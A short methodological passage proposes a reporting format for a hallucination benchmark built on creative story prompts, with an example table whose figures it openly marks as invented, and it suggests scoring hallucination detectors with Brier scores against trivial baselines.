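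For a hallucination benchmark with creative prompts, the division could follow the form, with looked-up facts on one side and judgments about permission and readers on the other. A report on model A might look like this, with invented details:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard | False claims count unless the prompt allowed the model to invent them |
| Intended reader | The person who wrote the prompt |
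| Outputs | 100 requests for stories, one output each, none removed |
| Raters | 30 adults from a general panel, three per output, plus two fact-checkers |
| Clear errors | 10% |
| Disputed outputs | 30%, mostly about remarks by real people |
| Range | 10–40% |
| Expected rate | 22% (95% interval 14–30%, covering raters and outputs) |
| Strict and lenient readers | 34% and 13% |
| Published data | Every vote with a rater number, the written reasons and the fact-checks |

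A report on a detector would replace the five lines of rates with the detector's accuracy on looked-up facts and its Brier scores on the questions that raters answered, with one score for unanimous items and another for disputed ones. For comparison, the report should include the scores of two trivial detectors, one that always predicts 50% and one that always predicts the typical split.
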